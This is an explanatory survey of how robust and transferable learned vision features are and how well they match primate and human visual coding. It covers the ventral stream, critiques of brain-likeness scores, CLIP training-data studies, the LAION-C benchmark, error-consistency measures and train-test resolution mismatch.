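# Robustness and transfer of learned neural representations, and how far they match biological sensory coding

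## Learned features, biological vision and the claims at stake

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network learns from examples what its middle layers should respond to, without programmers specifying it. Each input produces a pattern of activity in a layer, and researchers call this pattern the network's *representation* of the input, or its *features*. Brains also turn light and sound into patterns of activity, stage by stage, and since the early 2010s neuroscientists have used deep networks as models of that process, above all in vision. Engineers reuse learned features in systems that sort medical scans or steer robot arms. Both groups need to know how stable the features are when the input changes, what other tasks they are useful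 for, and whether they resemble activity in the brain.

### From pixels to features

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

$$h_l = f(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

Here $h_0$ is the image, $h_l$ is the list of activities in layer $l$, the matrix $W_l$ holds the weights, and $b_l$ holds constant offsets. A common choice of $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Without $f$, the stack would reduce to one weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing. Each entry of $h_l$ is a *unit*, loosely comparable to a neuron. The last layer gives a score for every possible label.

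Training changes the weights and offsets and usually leaves the wiring alone. At the start the weights are random, so the features are arbitrary mixtures of pixels. The training program then shows the network a labelled photograph and computes a loss, typically $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Calculus yields, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program nudges each weight that way:

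$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After millions of such steps on photographs, units in early layers usually respond to edges at particular angles and to patches of colour, and units in later layers to textures, parts and whole objects.

The training loss depends only on the network's output, so it does not directly favour features that still work in fog, help with other tasks, or respond like biological neurons. If trained features have these properties, they arise as by-products of training.

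Two designs dominate computer vision. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. A unit in an early layer responds to only a small window of the image, and this window widens with depth. Many such networks also pool neighbouring responses into one, which makes the output less sensitive to exact position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates each patch with information from all the others, using learned similarity weights (self-attention). Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, whereas a transformer has to learn most of this from data.

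### The route through the visual brain

Primates, like the network, must recognize a dog even though the light it reflects into the eye changes with distance, angle, lighting and background. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, reviewed what neuroscientists knew about how primates do this. Signals travel from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1), and then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This chain of cortical areas is called the *ventral stream*. Each area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT roughly 100 milliseconds after light hits the eye.

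Neurons respond to different features at different stages of the visual pathway. Many V1 neurons prefer edges at a particular angle. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises physiology showing that some V4 neurons are tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary and some IT neurons prefer more complex shapes. A neuron's receptive field, the patch of the visual field that drives it, also grows by a factor of about 2.5 from one stage to the next, according to *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization*. Convolutional networks show a similar progression, partly because neuroscience loosely inspired convolution and pooling.

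DiCarlo and colleagues describe the work of the ventral stream geometrically, with the firing rates of $n$ neurons as a point in $n$-dimensional space. All the views of one dog then form a curved surface, and all the views of one car form another. In the retina these surfaces are tangled together, like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. By IT they are flatter and further apart, so a weighted sum with a threshold can separate them. The answer is "dog" if $\sum_i w_i r_i > c$, where $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$. The stages in between put information already present in the retina into a form that a simple readout can use. In the experiments DiCarlo and colleagues review, such sums over a few hundred IT neurons perform almost perfectly on the tested objects, and the same sums still work after moderate changes of position, size and background. Researchers apply the same test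 to artificial networks with a *linear probe*, in which they freeze the features, train a linear classifier on them and see what it can distinguish.

The review assumes, as an explicit working hypothesis, that this process is a largely one-way cascade. The cortex also has dense connections from later areas back to earlier ones, and a rival school holds that these are essential to inferring objects from weak or noisy evidence.

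Claims about how neurons respond depend on the measurement method. Electrodes in the cortex record the electrical spikes of individual neurons or small groups with millisecond timing, but only where they are implanted, and mostly in monkeys. *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, by Papale, Wang and colleagues, contains macaque responses to more than 25,000 natural images. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, which reuses the recordings, reports that they came from 15 electrode arrays in V1, V4 and IT of two animals, which saw each image for 200 milliseconds with a grey screen in between. Most images appeared once, but a hundred appeared 30 times each so that researchers could average out much of the noise when testing a model's predictions.

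Human volunteers rarely have electrodes in their brains, so researchers usually measure brain activity from outside the head. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. It covers the whole brain in blocks a few millimetres wide, each containing a great many neurons, but it is slow because blood flow takes seconds to respond. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields of active neurons, which gives good timing but only a rough location. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) provides both kinds of recording for images of everyday objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the fMRI part covers thousands of images but only three people,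 and most comparisons between models and brains similarly use many images and very few people. The collection also includes 4.7 million similarity judgements from a much larger group.

### Three properties that come apart

*Robustness* means that a feature keeps its meaning when the input changes, so a number that represents a dog in a sunny park still represents a dog in fog. *Transferability* means that the feature is useful for a task it was not trained for. *Biological match* means that the feature resembles a neural code. In practice, this usually means that it predicts how neurons respond to images, or that it and the neural code treat the same pairs of images as similar. It is easy to conflate the three by assuming that, because brains are robust and versatile, whatever resembles a brain must be too.

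In a network that labels photographs, a late-layer unit that is active whenever a training image contains a dog could be one of several quite different kinds of unit.

One of them might be a perfect dog detector, active for dogs in fog, at night and in pencil sketches, and silent for everything else. That is as robust as a feature can be. It is also nearly useless for judging the dog's breed, its distance or which way it is about to run, because it carries a single yes or no. Nor does it look like a typical IT neuron. DiCarlo and colleagues show a representative one that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, with no obvious common thread, and they note that the most selective IT neurons tend to be the least tolerant of changes in position, size and clutter. (A weighted sum over many IT neurons could behave like the detector. The match fails at the level of the single unit.)

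Another candidate feature responds to the fine texture of fur. It transfers, because a new classifier could reuse it to tell cats from lizards or wool from plastic. But blurring the photograph or replacing it with a line drawing removes the texture, so the feature stops responding. People recognise line drawings of objects as fast as colour photographs, so their code for dogs cannot depend on fur alone.

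*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, at positions that gave away the category. Networks learned to classify by the patch rather than the animal. A "dog" feature learned this way fails when the patch is removed, and it is no use for other tasks. Yet for certain patch placements, these networks were as similar to macaque IT, on a standard measure, as networks trained normally on photographs. Bowers and colleagues object that a match on this score is not a real match. Even a real match would not guarantee robustness or transfer. IT neurons keep their preferences only over small to moderate changes in position and size, and a faithful copy of a code for everyday objects might help little with reading X-rays.

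### What people hope the features will do

A general-purpose agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions across many kinds of task. Three claims about such agents lean on the properties above:

1. Capable agents will perceive reliably in conditions they never met in training. This needs robustness.
2. One set of learned features will serve many tasks, so that nobody has to rebuild perception for each new job. This needs transferability.
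3. The concepts of these agents will resemble ours. This needs some kind of match with human representations, though perhaps at the level of what a concept covers and not of how neurons fire.

The last claim matters for safety as well as for science. An instruction not to hurt people may carry over to situations that an agent's designers never imagined if the agent's concept of "person" covers the same things as the human one. A concept that matches the human one only on the training data could differ from it in situations nobody has checked.

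Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a version of that claim from the likeness between deep networks and sensory cortex. He proposes that the cortex is a general learning device, and that the genome supplies little more than the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. He is arguing against the view from evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of specialised, largely innate modules. His main evidence is a 2000 experiment on ferrets in which surgeons redirected the nerves from the eye into the auditory cortex, which then developed edge-selective features like those of visual cortex. The animals could see with it, though less well than normal. He also cites blind people who navigate by echoes and process the clicks largely in what would have been visual cortex. Finally, he says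 that a wide variety of learning algorithms reproduce cortical features when they train on suitable sensory data.

He concludes from this that "the data is what matters". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, would run similar general-purpose learning on similar data, so by default it could end up with a similar range of minds. He takes the similarity between learned and cortical features as early evidence of the trend. The natural abstraction and Platonic representation hypotheses are related ideas that came later.

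His argument supports the other two claims less directly than it may seem. A learning *algorithm* that can produce a visual system or a speech recogniser, depending on its data, is general in a different sense from a set of *features* that serves many tasks after training. Similarity to the cortex would support the claim about reliable perception only if it included whatever makes primate vision tolerant of change.

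A commenter under the post raised objections that remain strong. Specialised brain regions sit in the same places in different people, and even in different species. Damage to them can cause narrow deficits, such as face blindness, that often never fully heal. Convolutional networks share weights across positions, which no known biological system does, and they need far more labelled examples than people do, which suggests that people start with stronger built-in assumptions. Cannell replied that a general learner would also show specific deficits after damage, because what it has learned has to be stored somewhere. Cannell also argued that the rewiring results are decisive evidence against innate circuitry, at least in the cortex.

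Neuroscientists who use deep networks as models generally make a narrower claim, about vision rather than minds. In the goal-driven approach, as *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* describes it, researchers train a network only to categorise objects, then use the activity of its next-to-last layer to predict the firing of IT neurons. The predictions were good enough for Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) to title their paper *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *STSBench*, still call such networks "remarkably effective" at predicting responses in the ventral stream.

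### The case against reading likeness from prediction

Bowers and colleagues accept that deep networks predict these data better than any other model, but deny that this makes the networks good models of human vision. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock without sharing any of its mechanism.

They mainly object to the method. In what they call a prediction-based experiment, researchers show a model and a brain the same varied photographs, average over all the ways the images differ, and report one number. Researchers cannot tell from that number which property of the images produced the agreement. Shape, texture and colour are correlated in natural photographs, so a network that responds to texture could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. Psychologists normally run controlled experiments instead, in which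 they vary one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see what changes. The focus on prediction also excludes older psychological theories that explain the results of many controlled experiments but cannot take a photograph as input.

Bowers and colleagues argue that networks have mostly failed to behave like people in controlled experiments. In one of their examples, networks learned to judge whether two shapes were the same or different in several styles of drawing, but still failed on some styles they had not seen. People do this easily without any training. Another example is *uncrowding*. People find it harder to judge the offset between two short lines when a square surrounds them, but easier again when more squares appear alongside. Standard networks do not reproduce this recovery, which suggests that they do not group the squares into a pattern as people do. Networks can also do things that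 people cannot, such as memorising arbitrary labels for about a million images of random static.

They also have a reason to expect the mismatch. Designers train most of these networks to classify objects, whereas human vision evolved under many pressures. They hold that the job of human vision is to estimate what is in the world, which also supports reasoning about it. They do not think it safe to assume that training on classification will remove the effects of such different starting points. Their main disagreement with Cannell is that he expects the data to dominate, whereas they expect the system's built-in structure and history to matter a great deal.

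Even if they are right, the conclusion is only about how closely networks match biological vision. A network could fail every test of uncrowding and still recognise dogs in fog or supply useful features to a robot.

*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes improving the data and learning algorithms while keeping the general approach. *MindSet* (2024) provides a toolbox for running key psychological experiments on networks, the kind of test that Bowers and colleagues want. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) argues that a successful model must explain and predict both observational data and the results of hypothesis-driven experiments.

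## What happens when test images differ from training images

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of images $P(X)$ changes between training and use, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each correct label $Y$ given the image $X$, stays the same. For example, foggy photographs may be rare in the training set and common on a mountain road, but fog does not change the correct label for a photograph of a dog. If people began to call wolves dogs as well, $P(Y \mid X)$ would change instead, and even perfectly stable features would not prevent the classifier from making errors.

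Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set as much as on the image. A blurred photograph, for example, can be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on sharp photographs but not for one whose training set included blurred ones. Much of the recent disagreement about robustness stems from such differences in training data.

In the 2010s the training set was usually ImageNet, about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, most of them clean photographs. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people with networks on photographs distorted with noise, blur, low contrast and so on. As the distortions got stronger, networks that had not been trained on them lost accuracy faster than people did. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, but the improvement did not carry over to others. Training on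 salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, barely improved accuracy on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, though the two look much alike to a person.

A year later, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which became the standard test. It applies four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as pixelation) to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five strengths. The test assumes that the network never trained on anything like these corruptions, but this assumption began to fail quite early. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues found that some training tricks raised ImageNet-C scores only because they resembled its corruptions, as *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

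### Correcting for ordinary accuracy

A network that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on altered ones too, so a gain under shift may only reflect a better classifier overall. *Effective robustness*, a measure from Taori and colleagues (2020), separates the two. Researchers plot many ordinary ImageNet-trained networks by their accuracy on ordinary test photographs and their accuracy under shift, and fit a line through the points. For a new network $f$,

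$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \hat{A}_{\text{shift}}\big(A_{\text{ord}}(f)\big)$$

where $A_{\text{shift}}$ is accuracy under shift, $A_{\text{ord}}$ is ordinary accuracy, and $\hat{A}_{\text{shift}}$ is what the line predicts from it.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is one example. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar *embeddings* (an embedding is the list of numbers that a network outputs for a whole input). CLIP can label a picture zero-shot by picking the description with the nearest embedding. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a version that scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For a network with that score, the line predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch,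 a set of black-and-white drawings of the same categories. The network scored 44.8%, so its effective robustness to sketches was about 31 percentage points.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses the same name for a different measure, accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy. This second use can mislead, because in those experiments longer training raised the ratio while the difference from the fitted line fell.

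Neither version measures whether two observers fail on the *same* images. Researchers use *error consistency* for that. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the fraction of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the fraction expected if their errors were independent. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person labels 90 of 100 images correctly and a network 80. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$ of the images. If they actually agree on 84, then $\kappa = (0.84 - 0.74)/0.26 \approx 0.38$. Both are right on 77 images and both are wrong on 7, compared with 72 and 2 expected by chance.

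A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the network and the person succeed and fail on the same images. But $\kappa$ cannot reach 1 when their accuracies differ. Even if the network failed on every image the person got wrong, $\kappa$ in this example would be only about 0.62. A low value therefore needs careful interpretation, ideally by comparison with the value for two people.

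### The dispute over CLIP's training data

CLIP may have scored well on sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs because it had seen similar images in training, rather than because it was much more robust. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, and LAION-400M, the public dataset used to train open copies of CLIP, is about as large. The web has many blurry photographs, images with JPEG artefacts and drawings of dogs, so test images that are out-of-distribution for ImageNet may not be out-of-distribution for LAION.

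In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with a sketch's similarity to the training data, from 35% on sketches without a close counterpart to 69% on those with duplicates.

That is only a correlation, so they intervened. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, measuring similarity by the angle between embeddings from another CLIP model. They then deleted every image in the web data that was more similar to the sketch than that, so the remaining web data was no more similar to any test sketch than ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. (This is the network with 31 points of effective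 robustness.) Highly similar images helped a little but could not explain most of the advantage.

A year later, much the same group reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed a whole style of image instead of the closest matches. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural photographs, *renditions* (sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with flat or simplified texture) or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Using strict thresholds, they obtained 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

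CLIP trained on the photographs alone scored 17.8% on the cleaned rendition tests, while a network trained on 57 million images drawn at random from the same web data scored 39.6%. The photograph-trained network was slightly ahead on cleaned photographic tests, at 39.7% against 37.0%, so it was not simply a worse network. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the rendition score to 40.8%.

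Both results can hold because they concern different deletions. Pruning by similarity removed, for example, the drawings of dogs that most resembled the test drawings of dogs, but left other drawings of dogs and drawings of other animals and objects. Applying the 2024 classifier to the pruned dataset showed that at least 6.4% of it, around 11 million images, still consisted of renditions. CLIP could have learned from those how drawings relate to things in general and applied that to the test drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had left open in 2023 whether CLIP combines sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. CLIP therefore handles new drawings well after training on many other drawings, but much less well after training on almost none.

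The CLIP trained only on photographs still scored far above chance on renditions, and networks that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given rendition score. On harder photographic tests, with unusual viewpoints or confusing scenes, the photograph-only CLIP was as effectively robust as one trained on all the image types. The experiments used a fairly small version of CLIP, and the largest set of pure photographs was a fraction of the size of commercial training sets. The main reason to expect the result to hold at larger scale is that the relative loss on renditions hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

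### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

If the web already contains blurred images and sketches, a fair test of web-trained models needs images that almost nobody would post. Li and colleagues built LAION-C from such images, using six synthetic distortions. They grouped ImageNet's categories into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 validation photographs per class, producing over 130,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset.

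In the human experiment, 19 students looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons, with a small bonus for good performance. This gave 11,400 trials. Each student saw two of the distortions, so only about six people judged each one.

The scores below are percentages averaged over the five strengths, and guessing would give about 6%. The model column shows the best score for each distortion among the models that Li and colleagues list individually.

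| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | redraws it as short bent line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | shifts strips sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
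| Geometric Shapes | covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. The highest human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%, and people overall averaged 47.0%. A ResNet-50, the type of convolutional network that dominated the field in the 2010s, scored 19.9%. People were clearly ahead in the 2018 comparison, and Li and colleagues call the change a paradigm shift. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how multimodal systems released in 2026 would perform.

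The distortions in LAION-C may not be entirely unfamiliar to the models tested on it. Its images are further from the LAION data than ImageNet-C's are, at about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of distance between sets of images, computed on CLIP's features. But several of the leading models, including EVA, were trained partly by reconstructing hidden patches of images, and the Stickers and Geometric Shapes distortions also hide patches. Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the models' success on those two distortions. The scores they report only partly fit this explanation. BEiT v2, which also trains on hidden patches, gets 43.8% on Stickers, well above a much larger CLIP-based model at 24.6%, but it gets 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, not far above guessing.

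Stickers cover about two thirds of the object at the weakest strength and 92% at the strongest. With so little of a dog visible, a model that still labels the image "dog" is probably using the grass around it. Li and colleagues think this partly explains why models outperform people on Stickers. Using the grass raises benchmark accuracy but would fail for a dog on a boat. People beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines, which alter the whole image and leave no background intact.

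The averages also depend on how strong the researchers made the distortions. They set the top level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing. Different levels could widen or narrow the gap, but would be very unlikely to reverse a lead as large as the one on Luminance Checkerboard.

A fine-tuning experiment tested whether the distorted images could still be classified. The researchers further trained a large CLIP-based vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. The Stickers gain may be overstated, since the paper's own breakdown by strength averages to about 45% before and 61% after, with only 14.3% at the strongest level. Still, most of the images retain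 enough information to identify the class. Much as in 2018, the networks could not use this information with their original features but could after a little training on the exact distortion.

Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text (a figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45), about the same as for older and much weaker models. Li and colleagues conclude that vision models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The results on background cues also support this conclusion. But only one person saw each test image, so the experiment could not measure how consistent two people would be with each other on these distortions.

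### Ordinary edits still move the features

Web-trained models have already seen many blurred and JPEG-compressed images, which might make them robust to both. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far nine edits to photographs moved the embeddings of six models. The edits included JPEG compression, changes of brightness and contrast, noise, fog and several kinds of blur. Four of the models were versions of CLIP, and two were versions of Meta's DINOv2, which learns from images without captions.

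These embeddings all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. For one photograph and one type of edit, the researchers collect the embeddings of the original and its edited versions and find the smallest ball that contains them all:

$$r = \min_{c} \, \max_{k} \, \lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is photograph $x$ after the edit at strength $k$, $f$ gives the embedding, and $c$ is the centre of the ball. The radius $r$ is 0 if the edit doesn't change the embedding and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly around the sphere. A large CLIP model was less stable than a DINOv2 model of the same size under JPEG compression, with an average radius of 0.084 compared with 0.038, but more stable under defocus blur, with 0.108 compared with 0.146. Transformer versions of CLIP were more stable than convolutional ones. Larger CLIP models were mostly less stable than smaller ones, while the larger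 DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

The movement lowers accuracy. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 65.1% under JPEG compression and to 59.0% under glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass. The accuracy of a linear probe on DINOv2 fell from 86.6% to 84.6% under compression and to 82.9% under blur. Across photographs, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the embeddings alone were enough to predict the loss.

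Liu and colleagues judge all six models "generally non-robust". That seems harsh for a loss of two or three points under JPEG compression, and fairer for a loss of nine under blur. They set no threshold for robustness and tested no people. General-purpose features also should not stay the same under every edit, because if brightness did not affect them, a later system could not use them to detect whether a lamp is on. The experiment does show that the presence of edited images in the training data does not make the features invariant to those edits.

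They also tried to remedy this with further training on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. One training term pulled each edited image's embedding towards that of the original, and a second kept the embeddings of unedited images near their old positions. When the edit was JPEG compression, the features became more stable and ordinary accuracy barely changed. The 2018 result on noise raises the question of how far such training helps with edits it did not include.

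### Comparing errors at matched difficulty

Comparisons of human and network errors have tended to pool mild and severe distortions, or to match them by eye. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put distortions on a common scale of difficulty for people. They reanalysed a public dataset from 2021 in which four people had judged the images in each of 65 conditions, where a condition is one type of distortion at one strength. The score of a condition is

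$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, after the transformation $l = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation across the undistorted results. If people scored 95% on clean images, with $s_u = 0.5$, and 80% on blurred ones, $\Delta$ would be about $-3.1$. Any other distortion that lowered them to 80% would get the same score, however different it looked.

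The scores fell into four groups, labelled reference, near, far and extreme. People were guessing in the extreme group, so agreement between their errors and a network's is uninformative. Earlier studies that averaged over all strengths included such images.

In the near group, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. In the far group, their errors varied more from person to person. Networks agreed with people less than people agreed with each other in almost every comparison, and Xu and colleagues describe agreement between people as a ceiling that no model approaches. LAION-C lacks this comparison, but the distortions tested here are older and more ordinary than those in LAION-C.

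Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers in the easier near group, but less human-like errors in the harder far group. Under strong blur or uniform noise, the error consistency of convolutional networks with people fell almost to zero. CLIP and BLIP, which both learn from images with captions, were the most consistently human-like across the two groups. The researchers suggest that language steers these models towards human-like confusions. This is uncertain because such models also train on more varied images. Web data includes blurred and low-contrast images, so familiarity with these distortions could produce some of the same advantage.

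A different comparison starts from the whole pattern of confusions. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off*, count how often each observer labels a dog as a cat, a boat as a car, and so on for 16 classes. They treat the observer as a noisy channel from the true class to the response. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the least information such a channel must carry to keep the average cost of errors below a limit $D$:

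$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \le D} I(X; \hat{X})$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the true class and the response, and $d$ is the penalty for a confusion, which the researchers infer from the errors. A steep curve means each further cut in errors takes a lot of extra information. High curvature means the slope changes sharply along the curve, which they interpret as a sign of brittleness.

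They applied this to 18 networks and to human data from 2018 and 2021. Most networks had steeper, more curved trade-offs than people. CLIP's accuracy differed from people's by no more than chance could explain, but its trade-off differed in both slope and curvature. Vision transformers as a group differed from people in slope but not detectably in curvature.

Training on corrupted images shifted the curves in different directions. One set of networks moved towards the human values but became less accurate. Another, trained on mixtures of corruptions, was more accurate than people and had a near-human slope, but its curvature dropped below the human level. The method uses only responses, so a human-like curve would not imply human-like internal features. Caglar and colleagues have not yet tested how much the values depend on choices such as how to smooth the confusion counts.

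## Changes of resolution and object size

The "resolution" of a network's input can mean the amount of detail in the image, the size of objects in pixels, or the number of positions at which the network computes features. Suppose a dog is 100 pixels wide in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking the photograph to 64 by 64 removes detail such as the texture of the fur, reduces the dog's width to 29 pixels, and leaves the network with fewer positions. Enlarging the shrunken photograph back to 224 by 224 restores the dog's width and the number of positions, but not the detail. Placing the original photograph in the middle of a blank square 448 pixels wide gives the network four times as many positions without changing the detail or the dog's width.

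Object size also changes without any resizing, for example when a robot's camera moves towards a cup.

### Objects look larger in training than in testing

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that the standard way of preparing ImageNet photographs tends to make objects look larger in training than in testing. In training, the software cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, so that the network sees many variants of the same picture. In testing, the software resizes the whole photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224. The training method zooms in on objects because it stretches only part of the photograph to full size.

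To see how much larger, take a square photograph with sides of $N$ pixels and an object $r$ pixels wide. If the random training crop has sides of $\sigma N$ pixels, the object's width in training and in testing is

$$r_{\text{train}} = \frac{K_{\text{train}}}{\sigma N}\, r, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = \frac{K_{\text{test}}^{\text{image}}}{N}\, r$$

where $K_{\text{train}} = 224$ and $K_{\text{test}}^{\text{image}} = 256$. Cutting out the centre afterwards does not change the object's width. Dividing one by the other gives

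$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \, \frac{K_{\text{test}}^{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

The software draws $\sigma$ at random between $\sigma_- = 0.28$ and $\sigma_+ = 1$, in such a way that the crop's share of the area, $\sigma^2$, is uniformly distributed. The probability density of $\sigma$ is then $2\sigma / (\sigma_+^2 - \sigma_-^2)$, and its average is

$$F = \int_{\sigma_-}^{\sigma_+} \frac{2\sigma^2}{\sigma_+^2 - \sigma_-^2}\, d\sigma = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{\sigma_+^3 - \sigma_-^3}{\sigma_+^2 - \sigma_-^2} \approx 0.71$$

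On average, a test object therefore appears at about $0.71 \times 256/224 \approx 0.81$ of its training size, which the paper gives as about 0.80. For the smallest training crops, the ratio is about a third.

Convolution handles changes in an object's position but not in its size. If a dog appears smaller in the image, each filter still spans the same number of pixels but covers a different part of the dog, so the network has to learn from examples what dogs look like at each size.

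If the mismatch in object size lowers accuracy, a network should do better on test images somewhat larger than its training crops. For 224-pixel crops, the predicted best size is 224 / 0.80 = 280 pixels. When Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on images of various sizes, it did best at 288. The second column below shows the accuracy of this unchanged network, in percent. The other two show its accuracy after the researchers retuned its last layers for the test size, and the accuracy of a new network trained at that size from the start.

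| Test size (pixels) | Trained at 224, unchanged | Trained at 224, last layers retuned | Trained at the test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 | 41.7 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| 224 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 | 78.6 | – |
| 384 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 76.6 | 78.4 | – |

The random zoom seems to be the main cause. When the researchers trained with crops of a fixed size instead, the largest gain they measured from bigger test images fell from 1.4 points to 0.6.

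### What retuning the last layers repairs

Object size explains only part of the collapse in accuracy at 64 pixels, and does not explain why accuracy falls again at 448. The number of positions the network averages over also matters. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a grid of activity for each of 2,048 features, and the network averages each grid into a single number before classifying. The grid is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image but only 2 by 2 for a 64-pixel image. If a feature were silent at each position with probability 0.75, independently of the other positions, its average would be exactly zero about 32% of the time over 4 positions and almost never over 49. In the real network, the share of zeros rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64. The share of values above 2 also rose, from 1.2% to 11.9%, because a strong response at one position was averaged with only 3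 others instead of 48. The classifier therefore received values distributed differently from the 49-position averages it was trained on.

To address this, the researchers retuned the network on ImageNet at the new size, changing only the classifier and the last batch normalisation layer, which rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread. A simpler fix, a formula that mapped the overall distribution of averages back to the original one, did not raise accuracy, probably because one formula cannot correct each of the 2,048 features.

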